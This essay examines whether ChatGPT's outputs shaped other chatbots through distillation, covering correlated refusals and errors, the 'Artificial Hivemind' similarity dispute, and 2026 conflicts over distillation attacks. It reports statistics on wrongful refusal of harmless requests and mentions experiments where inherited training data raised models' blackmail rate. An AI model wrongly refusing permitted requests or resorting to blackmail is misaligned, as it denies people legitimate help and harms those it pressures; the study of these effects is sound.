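H applies to refusals in the same way. Suppose three assistants each wrongly refuse 10 percent of harmless requests. If their refusals are independent, the share of requests that all three refuse will be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. If the actual share is 4 percent, H is 0.04 / 0.001 = 40. The maximum is 100, when all three refuse exactly the same requests. This maximum depends on the refusal rates, and would be only 4 for three assistants that each refused half of all requests. H is therefore hard to compare between groups of models with very different refusal rates.

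Each assistant refuses equally often whether H is 1 or 40, but a higher H makes it harder for a user to get an answer by switching assistants. If refusals are independent (H = 1), a user refused by one assistant has a 99 percent chance of getting an answer from at least one of the other two. If H is 40, that chance falls to 60 percent, and the number of harmless requests that all three refuse rises from 100 to 4,000 in every 100,000.

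A novelist whose question about poison is among those 4,000 gets no answer and may have to drop the scene that depended on it. She may also conclude from three similar refusals that her question was improper, although all three could come from the same mistake. Someone who can use only the assistant supplied by an employer or school loses 10 percent of answers, whatever the value of H.

For products that people choose between, Bommasani and colleagues suggest another measure, the average of each person's best result divided by the average result of the best single system. For the three assistants, this is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.4, and it would be 0.01 if refusals were independent. A value of 1 would mean that having a choice didn't help at all.

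The analogy with hiring fails because jobs are scarce. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work however the firms rank them. A shared algorithm changes who those ten are but not their number. If every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, a shared algorithm would exclude more people than different algorithms would, but then using different algorithms would have to create extra jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect.

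An assistant, however, can answer everyone whose request passes its threshold without taking anything from other users, so Hedden and Raghavan's main reply to the worry about exclusion doesn't apply to refusals.

In other ways the worry is weaker for chatbots. The loss Kleinberg and Raghavan describe arises because firms compete for the same people, and assistants answering questions don't compete in a similar way. A user who is refused can reword the request in seconds, search the web or run an "uncensored" model, and not getting an answer usually does less harm than not getting a job. For truly dangerous requests, developers want their refusals to overlap, since someone planning harm needs only one assistant that answers.

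In practice, different models refuse many of the same prompts. *FalseReject* compares the refusals of seven models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67 percent of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77 percent of those that Claude refused. The overlap was above 80 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which seem to have refused mostly prompts that other models also refused.

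Calculating H from these percentages also requires each model's overall refusal rate on the same prompts. For example, if Claude refused 67 percent of all the prompts, its observed overlap with GPT-4.5 would be exactly what we'd expect if the two models refused independently. If Claude refused 20 percent, H for the pair would be about 3.4.

### Correlated errors across language models

Researchers have measured wrong answers more thoroughly than refusals. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

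| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher for models from the same company and, on Hugging Face, for models with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues did not test whether two models had learned from the same teacher.

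Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A common origin seems likely, but the answers alone can't show what it was.

They also simulated hiring with 20 language models. Each firm used a model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none, an H of roughly 60. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so the figure doesn't show that 20 percent were wrongly rejected.

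A second simulation limited each firm to one hire and used human ratings of the applicants, which made it closer to Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. As their theory suggests, among the language-model arrangements, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. But they did best with the newest models from several companies, because those models' accuracy outweighed the disadvantage of having more correlated errors than a random selection.

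Models from competing companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Spiro lists shared web text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but doesn't separate their effects.

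His measure of error makes the correlation look more alarming than it is. He subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast probability. If one forecaster always says 30 percent and another always says 60 percent, their errors are perfectly correlated, because only the outcome changes. A surprising event also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they share nothing else.

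Differences in difficulty cause a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. Two unrelated students will both get the easy exam questions right and the hard ones wrong, so they will agree more often than their overall marks predict. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

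Jo and colleagues' correction can also hide real similarity. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations nearly vanished, because the method treated any question that all of these models missed as hard. The correlations reappeared as they added other companies' models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models clustered by developer and model family more than by subject or accuracy, so they concluded that at least some of the similarity there was real. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) likewise found that 50 models resembled one another but still gave varied results when the prompts changed.

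Difficulty alone could explain the invented refusal example. Suppose that 10 percent of harmless requests contain an alarming word like "kill". Each assistant refuses 74 percent of these and 2.9 percent of the others, and the three decide independently on each request. Each then refuses about 10 percent of all requests, as before. All three refuse about 40 percent of the alarming requests (0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74), which is about 4 percent of all requests. H is again about 40, even if the assistants shared no training data.

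This explanation doesn't help the users with alarming requests. A high H describes how many people every system fails, but it can't show whether copying or a common weakness caused the failures. The weakness could come from the base models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a few fine-tuning examples strengthened metaphors a base model already favored, but introduced implausible ones only after several repetitions.

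### Different models from one dataset

Even if shared data causes shared failures, developers might still be able to train varied models on the same dataset. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this is possible in theory. Its benchmark is a set of models trained on independent samples. If each of these models has a 10 percent chance of getting a particular person's case wrong, three of them will all get it wrong only 0.1 percent of the time.

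When models are trained on one shared sample, whether they fail together depends on where their mistakes come from. Some mistakes come from random choices made during training, and retraining with new random choices can produce a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works well for "replicable" methods, which almost always produce the same model from different samples if the random choices are the same. The model's mistakes therefore depend mostly on those choices, so models trained with different choices are much less likely to fail together.

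Other mistakes come from the sample. Suppose a group of qualified applicants makes up 0.1 percent of the population and a lender has 1,000 past records. The chance that the records include no one from this group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Every model trained on such a sample may then reject the whole group, however often the lender repeats the training. The lender would need about 4,600 records to bring the chance below 1 percent. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, preventing such shared failures requires more data, and that the amount needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable probability that all the models fail together.

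The theory covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that the training examples usually have the right answers. If a chat dataset lacks harmless questions about poison, adding some with good answers should help. If ChatGPT refused those questions, adding more of its refusals would reinforce the mistake, and developers would have to replace the answers.

### Whether ChatGPT's data is the cause

No study appears to have isolated shared ChatGPT data as a cause of shared failures. Bommasani and colleagues controlled which models shared data but didn't test chatbots. The studies of language models compared finished products, which differed in training data, base model and developer policy all at once. The 2026 experiments on hereditary traits controlled the teacher, but they measured how much each student took on its teacher's behavior, not how often several students failed together.

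Vicuna refused far fewer harmless requests than Llama 2 Chat and fewer than GPT-3.5, which gives some reason to doubt a large effect. But different refusal rates don't rule out shared failures, because the more permissive assistant may refuse only requests that the other also refuses. *FalseReject* found roughly this pattern for Qwen and DeepSeek.

A direct test would train several base models from different developers on answers to the same prompts. In one condition, every model would train on ChatGPT's answers. In the other, each would train on answers from a different source, with one set written by people. The experimenters would then compare H between the conditions on new harmless requests, separately for those that sound alarming and those that don't. If H were higher in the ChatGPT condition for both kinds of request, the shared source of answers would be the likely cause. Repeating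 that condition with different prompts for each model would show whether developers can avoid the overlap by collecting their own ChatGPT conversations or need a different source.

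## The dispute over whether chat models answer alike

Chatbots can also resemble each other when nothing has gone wrong. A request for a metaphor or a story idea has many possible answers, so if unrelated chatbots keep giving the same one, they may have learned it from a common source. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, October 2025) reported that chatbots from different companies gave strikingly similar answers to such requests. Critics soon questioned how the paper measured similarity, and the method matters for judging whether ChatGPT's text could be the source.

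### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 language models, which answered each one 50 times, and examined 25 of the models in detail.

To compare answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of embeddings a and b:

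cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the geometric length of the vector a. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and texts on unrelated subjects usually score close to 0.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 answers came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

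The paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models' answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues listed pretraining data, chat training, memorization and contamination as possible causes of the similarity, but didn't test them. Training on ChatGPT's answers could contribute to several of these.

They did find one way models could converge without copying anyone's text. When people rated several answers about equally good, reward models' scores agreed less well with theirs. A reward model may therefore favor one of several equally good answers, and a chatbot trained on its scores would learn to overuse that answer.

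### One river and many rarer images

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read all 750 answers about time and record what each one compared time to. They also relabeled 2,150 of the original answers, which came from 43 open-weight models and were shared by Jiang and colleagues.

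| Image for time | Share of the 750 new answers | Share of the 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The new shares add up to more than 100 percent because 132 answers offered a choice of several metaphors. Sculptors were the second most common image in the new answers, at 18.4 percent, and there were many rarer images, such as glaciers, candles and trains. The answers therefore don't form two groups in either set.

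The two groups seem to have resulted from how Jiang and colleagues displayed the answers. Their chart reduced each embedding to two dimensions, and a similar chart of the new data captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to the fuller data found at least four groups for every topic. The October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* calls the weaver a secondary group.

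The models still don't look very original after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of images, which would be 2 if half the answers used a river and half a weaver. Among the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, it was 1.86, so by that measure these answers were slightly more concentrated than the original description implied.

But time was also an unusually favorable example for the hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including friendship, food and the internet, and individual models repeated themselves most when the topic was time.

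### How similar is too similar

The more serious criticism is that the baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, which had a median similarity of only about 0.11. One such pair might be an advertisement for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them.

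Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline that uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief." They identified these pairs in two ways, by having Claude label each answer's main idea and by clustering the answers' embeddings.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
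| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, according to Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the embeddings | 61% | 32% |

Between a fifth and a third of the pairs of answers with different ideas had an embedding similarity above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. These answers share a topic, a language and a chatbot's tone, which is enough to make their embeddings similar.

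Jiang and colleagues' pairs still passed 0.8 about 1.9 or 3.1 times as often, depending on the method. But their 61.2 percent comes from a test that compared each model's answers only with that model's other answers, so the ratio mostly reflects how much a model repeats itself and is weaker evidence about similarity between companies' models.

Average similarity can also hide what the answers have in common. Suppose that two river metaphors have an average similarity of 0.85 and two metaphors with different images have 0.70. If 80 percent of answers use a river and the rest each use a different image, 64 percent of pairs will share the river (0.8 × 0.8). The average will be

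0.64 × 0.85 + 0.36 × 0.70 = 0.796

A set of answers that all used the river, but with more varied wording, could also average 0.80. The average would be the same even though the first set contains many alternatives and this one contains none.

The count of eight models has a similar problem. If the 25 models' answers were completely interchangeable, a random 50 of the 1,250 would include about 21.9 models on average (25 × 0.875), because each model would have about a 12.5 percent chance of being absent. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows what count to expect from 25 independent writers.

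Even the stricter baseline doesn't show that chatbots are more alike than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people asked for a metaphor might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected language models had written most of them. In Jo and colleagues' study of models' test answers, the amount of excess agreement also depended on the baseline.

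### What prompting changes

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. They had tried min-p, a way of choosing each next word that is meant to make answers more varied, but the answers remained very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that one method's failure is weak evidence about others. Some of them had also reanalyzed the human ratings behind min-p and found no evidence that it increases variety.

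They then tried five rewordings of the request, chosen in advance, that asked for things like originality or an unexpected source of inspiration. Each one increased measured variety in roughly 80 to 92 percent of comparisons across 12 topics. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for "startling, unexpected imagery".

The best rewordings of the prompt reduced the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that Claude could classify. However, the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20 percent to around 40 percent, and the number of distinct ideas didn't increase significantly. The researchers didn't check the quality of the answers. Rewording the prompt therefore seems to make models repeat their most common idea less often, but there is little evidence that it broadens their range of ideas.

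This helps someone who wants an unusual metaphor, but most people will type the plain request and get the model's default. A company could add such an instruction to its system prompt, though, which would make the default more varied without retraining the model.

### Comparisons with people

In October 2026, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues added a human baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, the volunteer project, each with about three answers by different people. Each of 23 open-weight models answered every prompt 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were with the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues had used.

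The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text outside English, which makes their answers look more varied than they are. In general, the better a model could translate into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were compared with people's.

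This answers the objection that nobody had compared the models with people, at least for these prompts. The 0.750 figure is much closer to 0.657 than to the 0.11 that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline, so Schaeffer and colleagues were right that the old baseline exaggerated the effect.

It doesn't answer their question about ideas. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters, compared with 585 for the people's, and were probably formatted more uniformly. Two long, tidy answers may look similar even if they recommend different things. Davey and colleagues checked that length didn't explain why single models repeat themselves, but they didn't check this for the comparison between models. They also didn't label the ideas in the answers.

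An earlier study, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), controlled for format better. It gave creativity tests to 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork or a pair of pants. The study measured the distance between answers as 1 minus cosine similarity, so higher numbers mean more varied answers. The average distance was 0.738 for people and 0.459 for models.

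When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the averages were 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models. This gap was about half as large as the one for full answers, which suggests that format had contributed to the larger gap. But one-word answers can show almost no writing style, so the models' answers must also have been more alike in content than people's. Telling the models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" raised their average on the full answers to 0.576, still well below people's.

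*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in practical work when it compared math exercises and essay feedback written by models with those written by people. The models' texts were 51 percent more similar to one another in meaning and used a narrower range of teaching methods. These studies are fairly strong evidence that chatbots' answers vary less than people's, though the size of the difference depends heavily on the task and the measure.

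### What similarity can show about ChatGPT

None of this shows that the models learned their answers from ChatGPT. Lee and colleagues, who also studied models' false claims about their identity, treated similar answers as a sign of distillation. But two models' answers can be very similar before one imitates the other. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model's answers had a similarity of 0.788 to its teacher's before it trained on the teacher's answers and 0.862 afterward. For a Llama model, the score rose from 0.814 to 0.874. The final scores alone would therefore greatly overstate the effect of imitation.

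Models known to be related don't always give noticeably similar answers either. Wenger and Kenett found that answers from five Llama models varied almost as much as those from unrelated models, with average distances of 0.441 and 0.445 respectively. *Spanner* (2026), which tests ways of tracing a model's origins, reports that student models trained to imitate a teacher were closer on average to their own base model than to the teacher, on a measure based on outputs. It compared only a few pairs, and the uncertainty is large.

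Base models may already tend toward certain answers. Fortier and colleagues asked three of them to complete a metaphor about time. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 gave varied answers, including a worm and a rubber band. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, Llama 3.1 answered with a river 87 percent of the time. OLMo 3 answered with a thief 85 percent of the time, and Qwen3 did so 76 percent of the time.

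Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, none of them about time, and it still developed a strong preference for one image.

They concluded that fine-tuning reveals preferences from pretraining. That is plausible for these metaphors, but ChatGPT's answers on the web could also be responsible, as with the chatbot-like refusals of newer base models. Repeating the test on Pythia or the original LLaMA would help separate the two explanations.

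*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) has the closest test of whether training on ChatGPT's data makes models answer alike. The researchers trained a classifier to tell whether a Llama or a Gemma had written an answer, and it was right 96.5 percent of the time. After they fine-tuned both base models on UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-generated dialogues, the classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

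They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one Qwen base model on Llama's answers and, separately, on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. The classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9 percent of the time, whereas training on a single source had made different base models sound alike.

This is strong evidence that shared ChatGPT data can make chatbots hard to tell apart. But the experiment didn't include two models trained on the same human-written answers, and such a pair might have become just as similar. A classifier can also tell models apart by their formatting and characteristic words, like the lists and tone that the Berkeley students copied, so two models that it confuses might still use different metaphors.

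The paper's other result shows that models resemble each other, but not which one copied the other. The researchers left a model out of the classifier's training, then had the classifier attribute that model's answers to one of the five remaining models. It attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but it had to pick one of the five, and ChatGPT may have had the most typical style. It also attributed 55.9 percent of ChatGPT's own answers to Phi-4, even though Phi-4 is a later model that Microsoft trained largely on OpenAI's text.

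Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of OLMo 3 that share a base model. The version fine-tuned on reasoning traces from two teachers kept 38 percent of the base model's variety across 15 tasks. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning, kept 93 percent. These versions were trained on neither teachers' answers nor human-written examples, so the difference could come from fine-tuning of any kind.

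A third version started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and was trained further on a broader mixture that included answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It regained some of the lost variety at that stage, but lost it again in later training. So training on text from OpenAI's models doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured only how much each model repeated itself, and two repetitive models can still favor different answers.

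Models from different companies may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that, over three years of releases, the average distance between companies' answers to Jiang and colleagues' prompts fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), newer models from six major developers tended to give more conventional one-word answers than older models did. Developers training on each other's outputs could explain both trends, but so could similar training methods or more AI-written text on the web.

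A test like the one for shared refusals could isolate ChatGPT's contribution here too, if it used base models that predate ChatGPT. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of each model on ChatGPT's answers, another on people's answers and a third on another chatbot's answers. All three sets would answer the same questions and have similar lengths and formats. Researchers would then label the ideas in the models' answers to new requests and compare them with the ideas in ChatGPT's answers and in a new set written by people.

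If only the models trained on ChatGPT's answers converged on the ideas ChatGPT repeats most, that would be good evidence of inheritance. If all the models converged on the same idea, whichever chatbot they were trained on, the base models or human habits would be a better explanation. If each group converged on the ideas its own chatbot repeats most, the cause would be training on a single chatbot, and ChatGPT would matter mainly because so many developers chose it.

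The HC3 corpus could supply the first two sets of answers, once researchers had corrected for length. Another chatbot could supply the third by answering the same questions.

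## Whether ChatGPT's early defaults have lasted

In 2023 ChatGPT was the obvious chatbot to copy. OpenAI has since changed how its models refuse requests and describe themselves, and many developers now train on other companies' models. These changes allow a rough test of whether OpenAI's 2022 choices became a lasting industry norm.

If ChatGPT's early defaults became a norm, other chatbots should keep them even after OpenAI drops them and after their own developers switch to training on another model's answers. A developer that drops a default should also lose something, such as users, benchmark scores or months of work. If the defaults were a fashion, each chatbot should take on the manner of whichever model wrote its latest training answers, and developers should be able to drop an old default without losing much.

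Developers face common pressures that could preserve a habit whatever ChatGPT did in 2022, so persistence alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT's early choices still influence other models. Better evidence would be an arbitrary detail, such as a stock phrase, that survived in other models after OpenAI had dropped it.

### OpenAI's revisions

In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company now wanted refusals to be about one sentence long, with no preaching. The 82-word refusal of the question about the uranium bomb would not have met that standard.

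The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec kept neutrality as the default on contested questions but added that no topic was off limits, so a model should discuss such questions. In 2022 ChatGPT flatly denied having thoughts or feelings. By June 2025 OpenAI wanted its models to avoid confident claims either way about whether they were conscious, but Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behavior, acknowledged that month that they often still answered "no".

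Her admission is a small piece of evidence that the early defaults have lasted. OpenAI had written the new rule and controlled the training, yet the model kept giving the old answer. The cause could be older training data or the many web pages on which a chatbot denies having feelings.

OpenAI made a larger change with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had mostly trained earlier models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. For GPT-5 it introduced "safe completions", a training method that scores the answer itself on helpfulness and safety. A model trained this way can give part of what someone asked for, so a novelist asking about a poison might learn the symptoms but not the dose. GPT-5 could still refuse, but OpenAI wanted it to explain why and suggest a safe alternative.

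OpenAI has therefore dropped two of ChatGPT's original defaults, at least as policy, the moralizing refusal and the flat denial of inner experience. It has kept the neutral paragraph that balances both sides of an argument. That default can't be used for this test, because a chatbot that still writes this way could be following OpenAI's approach from 2022, OpenAI's approach from 2026 or its own developer's caution.

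### Old and new wording

Nobody appears to have compared how chatbots from 2023 and 2026 word refusals or describe themselves when given the same requests. Separate studies allow only a rough comparison.

GPT-4o's usual bare refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," keeps early ChatGPT's apology but drops the self-description and the moral lesson. Two Llama 3.1 models used similar templates. The study that reported these sentences excluded refusals that gave reasons, so although this looks like a shift across companies, the study can't show that long refusals had become rarer overall. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also came out in 2024, too early to show whether other companies kept flat refusals after OpenAI moved away from them.

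The phrase "As an AI language model" has not lasted as well. Hugging Face filtered similar disclaimers out of Zephyr's data in 2023, and by 2026 some developers treated the phrase as a sign of machine-written text. Nobody seems to have reported any loss from deleting it, so it looks more like a fashion than a norm. Kim and Kim's experiment also suggests that dropping stock refusals reduces safety only slightly.

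Persona claims have followed the teachers too, since confused models now name Anthropic or DeepSeek about as often as OpenAI.

### New teachers

Olmo 3 shows how far developers' choice of teacher model has shifted. The Allen Institute for AI, an American developer, fine-tuned it on answers from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

Other developers have also used Chinese models to train their own. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes generating answers with DeepSeek-R1 for models built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently but began its fine-tuning with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nathan Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026) that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models learned largely from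 Chinese open-weight models.

| Student | Known teachers |
|---|---|
| Vicuna (2023) | ChatGPT |
| Zephyr (2023) | GPT-3.5, with ratings by GPT-4 |
| Hermes 4 (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 and others, plus data kept from Hermes 3 |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, plus some GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in one version |
| Nemotron (2026) | Largely Chinese open-weight models |
| Inkling (2026) | Kimi K2.5, at the start of fine-tuning |

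These are mostly developers who publish their methods, so they may not represent the industry. Elon Musk disclosed xAI's practice only in 2026, when he was asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology and answered "Partly". LawAI also quotes him as saying "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

Switching to a different teacher model doesn't entirely remove ChatGPT's influence. A phrase or attitude could have passed from ChatGPT into the web pages used to train R1's base model, and later from R1's answers into Olmo 3. Other text and further training could have weakened it at each step. Kimi's history may be similar if Anthropic and OpenAI are right that Moonshot trained on their models' outputs. Inkling would then also have been trained indirectly on Claude, through Kimi.

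Developers also don't always move to the strongest model available. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, reports that the makers of two leading open datasets for reasoning, Olmo's and OpenThoughts, struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often taught better. This is the best evidence in the 2026 material that leaving an established source is hard. But it gives developers a reason to keep whichever teacher their method was built around, which for these projects was a reasoning model from 2025, not ChatGPT.

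### A toy calculation

Suppose ChatGPT writes 80 percent of the answers for one generation of chatbots and other sources write the rest. Those chatbots then write 80 percent of the answers for the next generation, and so on. If we credit each answer to ChatGPT in proportion to its writer's own share, ChatGPT's share after n generations is 0.8ⁿ. After five it is

0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33 percent

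Developers also reuse old datasets directly. Suppose instead that each generation takes 10 percent of its answers from the original ChatGPT dataset, 70 percent from the generation before and 20 percent from elsewhere. The share sₙ then follows

sₙ = 0.1 + 0.7 sₙ₋₁, starting from s₀ = 1

| Generation | Only the previous generation's answers | Some original data reused each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
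| 2 | 64% | 66% |
| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |
| 20 | 1% | 33% |

ChatGPT's share disappears in the first case but never falls below a third in the second, because every generation adds some of the original answers again. The percentages are invented, and real developers mix many sources in proportions they seldom publish. The comparison shows only that a small amount of reuse can matter more in the long run than a large share at the start.

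A small share of the data can also have a disproportionate influence on behavior. In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini's answers to less than 1 percent of the prompts were enough to raise the rate of blackmail.

Students can also exaggerate or soften a teacher's habit, as they did with blackmail and date confusion, and these small differences would compound over generations. If the first model showed a habit 20 percent of the time and each student showed it nine-tenths as often as its teacher, the rate would fall to about 12 percent after five generations. If each student instead showed it a tenth more often than its teacher, the rate would rise to about 32 percent, even if the share of data were the same.

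The values in generated training data also depend on who writes the prompts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of having Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek chose the political stance of these answers, although a count of sources would credit them to Claude because it wrote the text.

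Lambert thinks imitation now contributes less to a finished model's performance because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. But imitation may still determine much of how a model talks, and that effect may shrink more slowly. The Google DeepMind team found that Gemini had most of its safety-related behavior before any reinforcement learning. Lambert traces Chinese models' claims to be Claude to the stage at which they train on another model's text.

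### The disputes over copying in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's terms did little to stop people from training models on ChatGPT's answers. In early 2026 the leading American companies began to treat the copying of their models as a security threat. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and said the companies had mainly sought to copy Claude's skill in reasoning, programming and using software tools.

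Lambert replied the same day in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considered DeepSeek's exchanges too few to have a noticeable effect on its next model. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the other two companies' exchanges totaled roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That much text could meaningfully improve a model, though he warned that switching to a new teacher model sometimes makes the student model worse for unexpected reasons.

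Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, arguing that Chinese companies would keep progressing without access to American models. In this view, training on a frontier model's text mainly gives a student model an efficient start in reasoning.

In September OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of being behind the core of another campaign. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company published no technical evidence and declined to give more details for security reasons. Anthropic had at least described the kinds of evidence it relied on, but outsiders can't check either accusation.

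Both companies then reported much stronger defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that its defenses cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first released, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

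The legal restrictions also became more specific. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's revised usage policies took effect on the same day. They bar anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using those models to write training data, grade or rank answers, or select data. The ban also covers people who do this work for someone else. Under these rules, a developer could not openly repeat Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers or Zephyr's use of GPT-4's ratings.

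Open-model researchers mostly object to how broad the campaign is, not to stopping fraud. Lambert wants companies to call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" because distillation is an ordinary way of training models. He worries that Congress could make Chinese open-weight models legally risky to use, which would hurt American academics and small companies most. He has a stake in this, since he helped build Olmo using the outputs of both open and closed models, but others also defend distillation. Willison quotes an open letter that calls it part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale" copying. LawAI reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, has described legitimate distillation as a vital part of making open models.

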